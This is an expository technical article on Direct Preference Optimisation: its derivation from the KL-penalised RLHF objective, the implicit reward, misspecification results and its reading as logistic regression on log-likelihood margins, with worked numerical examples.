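# Direct Preference Optimisation: Its Pairwise Logistic Loss and How the Temperature Parameter Affects the Correction of Model Errors

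## Preference pairs, likelihoods and the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for adjusting a language model after its main training, using pairs of responses in which one carries the mark "better" and the other "worse". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for a two-stage procedure, which first trained a separate model to score responses and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO keeps the pairs and drops both stages: it trains the language model directly, with one logistic loss on how far its probabilities for the two responses have moved from those of a fixed starting model. A positive number β, the temperature, multiplies that movement inside the loss. (It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature that users set when a model generates text.)

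DPO spread quickly. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were still building preference datasets for these methods in 2025.

### The log-likelihood of a whole response

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added to the text, the model gives 0.77 to "the". The probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is the product of the two probabilities, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

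Products of many numbers below one soon become too small to handle, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is ln 0.44 + ln 0.77 = −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the log-likelihood of the response is

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A response's log-likelihood is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response. The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In a language model each action is the choice of a token, so "policy" here means the language model being trained, written π_θ, where θ is its adjustable weights.

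Because the log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, long responses tend to have low likelihoods. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-likelihood of −69.3. At 200 tokens it is −138.6, though no single token has become less likely. The raw log-likelihood is therefore a poor guide to quality. It is safer to compare the same response under two models, because both sums then run over the same tokens and the shared effect of length cancels, although a long response still has more tokens over which a difference can build up. Small changes per token also add up quickly. Raising the probability of each token in the 100-token response from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the log-likelihood by about 2, which makes the whole response about seven times as probable.

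### What supervised fine-tuning leaves uncorrected

A model trained only on web text continues the text it is given, even when the user wants something else. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, reproduce an early failure in which a model was prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, about the theory of gravity.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good responses and continue ordinary next-token training on them. The loss for each example is −log π(y | x), the negative log-likelihood of the good response y given the prompt x. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this with about 13,000 training prompts when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Fine-tuning improved the model a great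 deal, and labellers preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt.

Models still make mistakes after supervised fine-tuning, partly because of how the loss works. Each training example contains one response, and the loss falls as that response becomes more likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so some other responses must become less likely, but the data doesn't specify which. A fluent answer with one invented fact may share most of its wording with the correct answer, so training on the correct answer can make both more likely. The model also learns to reproduce whatever mixture of claims the human text contains. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers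 on the subject.

In the InstructGPT work, the supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, with their loss on held-out demonstrations getting worse. Yet further passes, up to sixteen, kept improving the ratings that people gave to their outputs. The likelihood a model assigns to good examples is evidently different from the quality of its outputs as readers judge it, even if the two improve together at first.

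A *residual mistake* is an error that a model still makes after supervised fine-tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model further on comparisons between responses, labellers preferred the result to the supervised model's output about 73% of the time, so the further training evidently removed many residual mistakes. The finished model, InstructGPT, still made up facts, hedged at length over simple questions and accepted instructions with false premises.

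### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair supplies the information that a demonstration lacks. It consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winner", l for "loser"). In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is "What is malaria?" The chosen response describes a serious disease that spreads through mosquito bites, and the rejected one reads "I don't know what malaria is." Another pair concerns garlic as a cure for colds. The chosen response says that garlic can help but may make you stink, and the rejected one calls it perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics. Neither response to the garlic question is reliable medical advice. The label records only which of the two responses was preferred, so a chosen response can still be quite bad.

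Pairs are easier to collect than demonstrations, because a judge can recognise the better answer without being able to write it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. Other datasets take their pairs from user votes on Reddit and StackExchange, or from the judgements of a strong language model. According to Lambert, the pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 take the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model in the same family about fifty times smaller.

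Human judges do not agree perfectly. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a sensible model of preference has to give a probability and not a verdict. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assigns each response a score r, the reward, and sets

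P(y_w preferred) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function. When the two scores are equal, it gives a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Negative differences mirror these values, so a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flatter towards both ends. Increasing the lead from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about one.

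Suppose that all the InstructGPT pairs were equally hard and that the labellers judged independently. Agreement of 73% would then require each labeller to pick the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 1.6. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real datasets surely mix obvious pairs with pairs that split labellers almost evenly.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves the result unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this property. The model is limited because it puts every response to a prompt on one scale. It therefore cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) or two groups of judges who want different things. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that conventional DPO inherits this assumption of uniform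 preferences, and that the trained model may then lean towards the majority's taste.

The Bradley–Terry model is closely related to ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one or more numbers. Suppose we know how many hours h each of twenty students revised and whether each passed the exam. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of passing, log(p / (1 − p)), lie on a straight line a + b·h, and the sigmoid turns that line back into a probability p. For one such set of students the best fit is about a = −4.1 and b = 1.5, which gives a 25% chance of passing after two hours and 87% after four. The best fit minimises the total log loss, to which each student contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A student who revises for four hours adds 0.14 to the total by passing, or 2.0 by failing. The coefficient b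 sets how much the log-odds rise with each extra hour. In the Bradley–Terry model the score difference r_w − r_l replaces the line, and the outcome in every row of the data is that the chosen response won.

### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback. It begins with a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer now gives a single number, r(x, y), in place of token probabilities. Training fits that number to the pairs by minimising the log loss of the Bradley–Terry model:

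−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. In a cross-validation test, reward models of this kind predicted the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This is about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. The reward model's score is still far from perfect, and the next stage optimises hard against it.

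In that stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

max over π_θ of E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E averages over prompts and over the responses the policy generates. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The policy begins as an identical copy, so the penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy diverges from the reference model.

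The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy. Suppose there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions changes the result, in this case to 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Because the objective averages over the policy's own responses, the penalty is severe when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write, and much milder when it only stops writing some of the things that the reference model would.

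The objective includes a penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores are reliable only for responses of roughly those kinds. Without the penalty, a policy trained to maximise the score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this problem, called overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy may otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Each unit of divergence offsets β units of reward, and the same β appears in the DPO loss.

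DPO also keeps the reference model, and it is not always obvious which model to use. People often reuse public preference datasets, whose responses came from another model that may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the model that produced the data.

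The older method worked, as InstructGPT showed, but it was cumbersome. PPO needs four models during training: the policy, the reference model, a reward model, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. DPO needs only the first two. PPO also requires the policy to generate new text throughout training, which is slow. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce the procedure in the open, and most models called "aligned" had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The penalised objective has an exact solution in theory, and DPO starts from that solution.

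## How the reward model drops out of the loss

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and suppose we already know the reward r(x, y) of every possible response. The penalised objective averages over the policy's own responses, so both of its terms fit inside one sum:

Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

The problem is to find the probabilities π(y | x) that make this sum as large as possible. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by rearrangement, following earlier work in reinforcement learning. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

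Σ_y π(y | x) [ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm, that of π divided by π_ref exp(r/β). This is almost a KL divergence, except that the numbers π_ref exp(r/β) do not add up to one. Their total is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

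The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the divergence, which is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, whose probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to add up to one.

A toy case makes this concrete. The prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", only three responses exist, and β is 0.5.

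| Response | r | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1 | 0.30 | 2.217 | 0.680 | 0.409 |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.544 | 0.167 | −0.091 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.153 | −0.591 |
| Total | | 1.00 | Z = 3.260 | 1.000 | |

The reference model gives the wrong city the highest probability, and the optimal policy gives it the lowest. The objective is 0.59 at π* and 0.40 at the reference model. A policy that always answered "Canberra" would get 0.398, slightly less than the reference model, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model (0.602) exceeds the gain in reward (0.6).

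If there were only three possible responses, we could compute the exact solution from this formula. But a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token responses, and Z(x) sums over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes the exact solution hard to use directly.

### Running the formula backwards

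DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = [β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + β log Z(x)]

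Z(x) is a sum over every response to x, so it has one value per prompt. The two responses being compared answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel if the responses answered different prompts, or if the label were a mark out of ten for a single response. Rankings of more than two responses also allow the cancellation, because under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of every fraction. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for that case.

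What remains is a preference probability with no reward in it:

P(y_w preferred) = σ(β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Every line so far has been an identity about π*, which nobody has. The last step is of a different kind. It puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and looks for the weights θ that make the recorded labels most probable. Write Δ for the margin, the policy's log-likelihood gap minus the reference model's:

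Δ = [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(βΔ)

and DPO minimises its average over the dataset. Computing it takes four log-likelihoods, three subtractions, a multiplication by β and a log-sigmoid.

The toy prompt's numbers match the algebra. For "Canberra" against "Sydney", the log-likelihood gap is 1.49 under π* and −0.51 under the reference model, so Δ is 2 and βΔ is 1, which equals the true difference in reward. Since σ(1) is 0.73, suppose that 73% of labels favour "Canberra". The average loss on this pair is then 0.693 before training, when Δ is zero, and 0.582 at π*. If training overshoots to Δ = 4, the loss rises to 0.665, so the minimum is at Δ = 2, the margin that the two-stage route would have produced.

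### The reward that remains

It is easy to read "no explicit reward model" as "no reward". DPO trains no separate reward network, but it still fits a reward. The implicit reward is

r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and the DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ written in. Before training, r̂ is zero for every response. Afterwards anyone with access to both models can compute it for any text and use it to rank responses that the policy never wrote.

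The implicit reward model doesn't necessarily rank responses well. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models that shared the same data, loss and starting network. The models differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit model applied a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, and the implicit one used the log-likelihood ratio. Across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit version performed worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of familiar material. It did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers explain that a log-likelihood depends on the particular tokens in a response. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise the reward of another that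 makes the same point in different words, and may even lower it.

Razin and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model told valid cycles from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it did not generate any valid cycles.

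The formula for r̂ explains this result, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct mistakes by training on pairs. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high reward and a negligible probability. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a reward margin of δ while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. If the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, a policy that answers correctly seven times in a million can already rank every pair perfectly.

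### Rewards that comparisons cannot separate

Rafailov and colleagues show that writing the reward as a log-likelihood ratio does not, at least in principle, rule out rewards that a separate network could have learned. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in every comparison. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Comparisons therefore cannot identify the true reward among equivalent ones, but finding the optimal policy does not require identifying it.

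By their Theorem 1, each of these classes contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some distribution π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. That term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class, and by the inverted formula it equals β log(π*/π_ref). Each class has only one reward of this form. If two of them differed by f(x), one distribution would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both distributions sum to one, so the multiplier must be one and f(x) must be zero.

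In the Australian example, the class includes the rewards (1, 0.5, 0), the same rewards with ten added to each, and the last column of the table, (0.409, −0.091, −0.591). Only the last has Z(x) = 1. DPO thus uses one representative from each class, without loss of generality.

The discarded term matters more in reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as a baseline that measures how much reward a policy starting from the reference model can get on the prompt. Omitting it does not change the optimum, but can make the gradient estimates very noisy. In PPO, the critic supplies this baseline and can be difficult to train.

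### What the equivalence takes for granted

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the two-stage route share an optimum even when the preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, as long as some finite reward minimises the reward-model loss. Unanimous labels break that condition. The two optima match because a policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so minimising one minimises the other. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and the three pairs are equally common. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so both methods leave the reference model unchanged. Bradley–Terry is still needed for the answer to be right, so the two methods can agree on a wrong one.

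Coverage is a stricter requirement. If the toy dataset compares only "Canberra" with "Sydney", the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is 4.43 at the optimum. A policy that answers "I don't know" 90% of the time, "Canberra" 8.2% and "Sydney" 1.8% has the same ratio, and so the same loss, as π*. Azar and colleagues give a similar three-response example, with infinitely many minimisers, for their squared-error variant of the loss, and the same reasoning applies to DPO. The two-stage route has some protection because it computes the KL penalty on text that the policy generates, so a drift towards "I don't know" would increase the penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, without coverage of all responses, a policy can meet their accuracy condition for DPO and still have a penalised objective of minus infinity. It is less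 clear that DPO would ever return such a policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence between the two methods also requires the optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. But Z(x) cancels whether or not this condition holds. If β is raised to 2.5 in the toy example, the optimal log-likelihood gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" is −0.51 + 1/2.5, or −0.11, so "Sydney" remains the more probable answer. The margin is 0.4, so βΔ is still 1, and DPO and the two-stage route arrive at this same policy as long as the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Yang and colleagues have found a defect in the target that the two methods share, which is serious for correcting errors but doesn't make their optimal policies differ.

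### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Theorem 1 shows that each class of rewards has some distribution π that fits it, but not that a particular neural network can produce that distribution. The derivation treats the policy as a table with a free entry for every prompt-response pair. A language model has far fewer weights than the table has entries, so changing one probability usually changes others.

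*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does when the network cannot represent π*. The policies that the network can represent correspond to a limited set of implicit rewards. If the true reward lies outside this set, DPO selects the reward in the set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. The two-stage method instead selects the available policy that earns the most reward after the penalty. The two methods give the same answer when the network can represent π*, but can give opposite answers when it cannot.

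Their example has three responses with true rewards A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C, so raising A always lowers B. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. People prefer A, and the policy can fit that preference only by increasing θ. With β = 1 and no other pairs, the fit is exact at θ = 1, where A has a probability of 0.67, C has 0.24, and B, the best response, has fallen from 0.33 to 0.09. The average reward falls to 0.85. A two-stage procedure given the true rewards would decrease θ instead. At θ = −0.5, B has a probability of 0.51 and the average reward is 1.20.

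The labels in this example are unlimited and follow Bradley–Terry exactly, training finds the true minimum, and the starting policy covers every response, so the result does not depend on scarce data or poor optimisation. If most of the pairs had compared A with B, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. The mix of comparisons in the dataset therefore decides whether the policy gets better or worse, even though it has no effect on the ideal optimum as long as coverage is complete.

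Whether DPO does better than the older two-stage method, reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, depends partly on which model is limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well and sometimes strictly better, because it does not use a separate reward model. If both are limited, either method can do better. They tested this in small experiments that limited one model at a time, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and an online version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. Reinforcement learning did better when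 the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was restricted to its last layers.

There is some reason to think the policy is usually the tighter constraint. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must express the same preference one token at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them. Shi and colleagues show that this can remove simplicity in the reward that would make it easier to learn. In a two-token task where the true reward depends on only k of d features, the reward model's error after n pairs shrinks roughly as k log d / n, but DPO's can shrink no faster than d/n.

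In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by asking why the strongest fine-tuning results come from methods that use a reward model, when such a model can lose information from the pairs but can't add any. The explanation with most support in their tests is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A simple judge is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. The Hamiltonian-cycle result is consistent with this, since it shows that an implicit reward can judge well even when the model behind it can't write the answer.

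Gopalan and colleagues also propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, and they are restricted to combinations that would not change the two-stage solution. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). The gain alone does not prove the diagnosis, because thousands of extra variables could also help by absorbing errors in the labels. A second experiment, on smaller models, gives stronger evidence. When the researchers trained only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside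 it, AuxDPO did much better than DPO, as expected if the policy's limits cause the problem.

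## The loss as logistic regression on log-likelihood margins

The DPO loss has the same form as the log loss in the first section's regression on exam results. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open-source implementation, describes the standard loss as a way "to fit a logistic regression".

Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −45 and the rejected response −40, so the rejected response is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and β is 0.1.

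| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | Policy's gap | Δ | βΔ | σ(βΔ) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −45 | −40 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Midway | −44.5 | −42.5 | −2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Later | −44 | −46 | +2 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.332 |

Each Δ is the policy's gap minus the reference model's gap of −5. The last column comes from the gradient, derived below.

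### Matching the terms

| Regression on exam results | DPO |
|---|---|
| One student | One preference pair |
| Outcome: pass or fail | Outcome: always "chosen wins" |
| Log-odds a + b·h | Log-odds βΔ |
| Intercept a | None |
| No offset | Fixed offset, −β times the reference model's gap |
| Slope b, estimated from the data | Scale β, set by hand |
| Training adjusts a and b | Training adjusts the network's weights, inside Δ |

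An outcome column with the same entry in every row looks odd, but it is only a matter of how the data are stored. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, write the loss with an explicit label a, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost:

−a log σ(u) − (1 − a) log(1 − σ(u))

Here u is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. If a pair has the loser first and the label 0, swapping the responses and changing the label to 1 leaves the loss the same, because 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u). Every pair can therefore be stored with the winner first.

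Having only positive labels would make a logistic regression with an intercept useless. If the regression predicted exam passes from hours studied and every student passed, the best fit would raise the intercept without limit and ignore the hours. DPO has no intercept, so training can lower the loss only by raising the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Swapping the two responses must also turn a probability p into 1 − p, which requires the score to change sign, and a constant intercept would prevent that. An intercept would make sense only if the pairs weren't sorted by preference, in which case it could measure a judge's tendency to favour whichever response came first.

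The reference model enters as a number added to each row. Writing the score out gives

βΔ = β × (policy's gap) − β × (reference model's gap)

and for the worked pair the second part contributes +0.5 from the first step of training to the last. Statisticians call such a known, unfitted term an offset, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses the same word for it in DPO. There is a practical benefit. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-likelihoods once, save two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory before training. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, puts the saving at about 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

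DPO can't estimate β from the data the way the exam regression estimates its slope b. Once every margin in the dataset is positive, a larger β lowers the loss on every pair without any change in the language model. A more basic difficulty applies to preference data in general. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that we can infer the size of a reward difference from choices between two options only relative to the noise in those choices. Doubling both the reward difference and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so someone has to choose the unit of reward.

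Khorasani and colleagues estimate part of the scale. They divide each prompt's score by a number between 0.5 and 2, which a small network produces. They fit this network before the main training run, using five auxiliary policies that each score only prompts they have not trained on, and then freeze it. The numbers must have a geometric mean of one over the training prompts, so the network can vary β between prompts, but the developer still chooses its overall level.

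### Where the likeness ends

In the exam regression the score is a straight line in the coefficients. DPO has this property only for unusually simple policies. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study policies of the form π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response. If the reference model has the same form, with weights θ_ref, the normalising constants cancel and

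Δ = (θ − θ_ref) · (φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l))

This is exactly logistic regression. The inputs are the differences between the two descriptions, and the coefficients are the changes in the weights. The loss is therefore convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Results from statistics carry over in this case. Zhou and colleagues use the reduction to show that DPO's error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, even when some labels are randomly flipped. An earlier analysis had established only 1/n^¼. A hundred times as much data reduces the error tenfold at the first rate and about threefold at the second. Han and colleagues use the related theory of experimental design to choose which pairs to send to annotators. Their selections made better use of a labelling budget than common rules of thumb in simulations and in DPO runs on film reviews and dialogue.

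In a real language model, the margin is generally not linear in the weights. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, get a linear margin by training only the network's last layer and starting with one-token responses. In their main example, the prompt contains a statement, such as a liking for safe investments, and asks whether the model would say it. The responses are "Yes" and "No". Training on one pair then also changes the margin of every other pair, by an amount that depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the two prompts are. If the prompts are similar, training on one pair raises the other's margin when their labels agree and lowers it when they conflict.

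With longer responses, the score βΔ is not linear in the trained weights, even if the lower layers are frozen. After the first token at which the responses differ, the model conditions on different text for each response, so the normalising constants of its predictions no longer cancel. If the whole network is trained, the representations change as well. The loss is still convex in βΔ but not in the weights, so the guarantees for logistic regression no longer hold and can serve only as a rough guide.

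A bigger network doesn't help with the second departure. An unrestricted regression could predict any probability for any pair, but DPO's score is always a difference between two numbers, one for each response. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the log-odds must therefore sum to zero around any triangle of responses, and that preferences with a consistent order can violate this constraint. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The first two preferences correspond to score differences of 1, which imply a difference of 2 between A and C, or a preference of 88%. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise keeps the order right but predicts about 66% for the neighbouring pairs and 80% for A against C, instead of 73% for all three.

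### The gradient and its error weight

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the gradient shows what one pair does to the model. Write z for βΔ. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(z)σ(−z), so the derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). The reference model's log-likelihoods are constants and drop out when we differentiate Δ with respect to θ. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

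−βσ(−βΔ) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

The bracketed term sets the direction of the update. A step against the gradient raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, as far as the network can do both at once. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the error weight, which for the worked pair is 0.5 at the start, 0.426 midway and 0.332 later. Because the whole pair shares one weight, it scales the update equally for every token in both responses. The β in front also affects the size of the step, and a later section covers both effects.

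The main text of Rafailov and colleagues' paper is a better reference for the original derivation than the appendix, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid. That swap would make a pair's weight grow as the model improves on that pair.

The weight is equivalent to the residual in logistic regression, which is the outcome minus the predicted probability. In any logistic regression, each row changes the coefficients in proportion to its residual. The student who revises for four hours has an 87% predicted chance of passing, so a pass leaves a residual of 0.13, while a fail leaves −0.87 and changes the coefficients more. In DPO the outcome is always 1 and the predicted probability is σ(βΔ), so the residual is 1 − σ(βΔ), which equals σ(−βΔ).

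### Error relative to the reference model

Whether a pair is "surprising" depends on the implicit reward, which measures change since the start of training. Every pair therefore begins with a margin of zero and a weight of one half (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). Suppose the reference model already has the right order for a second pair, with log-likelihoods of −40 for the chosen response and −45 for the rejected one. This pair starts with the same weight as the worked pair, 0.5. If both margins then grow to 3, both weights fall to 0.426, although the policy now favours the chosen response by 8 in the second pair and still favours the rejected response by 2 in the worked pair.

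Without the offset, each pair's score would be β times the policy's gap. The worked pair would start at −0.5 with a weight of 0.622, and the second at +0.5 with a weight of 0.378. Subtracting the reference model's gap removes this difference, so the starting weights do not reflect which pairs the model gets wrong.

A pair's DPO weight rises above 0.5 only when training has pushed its log-likelihood margin below the reference model's. If updates on other pairs left the worked pair's log-likelihoods at −47 and −38, Δ would be −4 and the weight 0.599.

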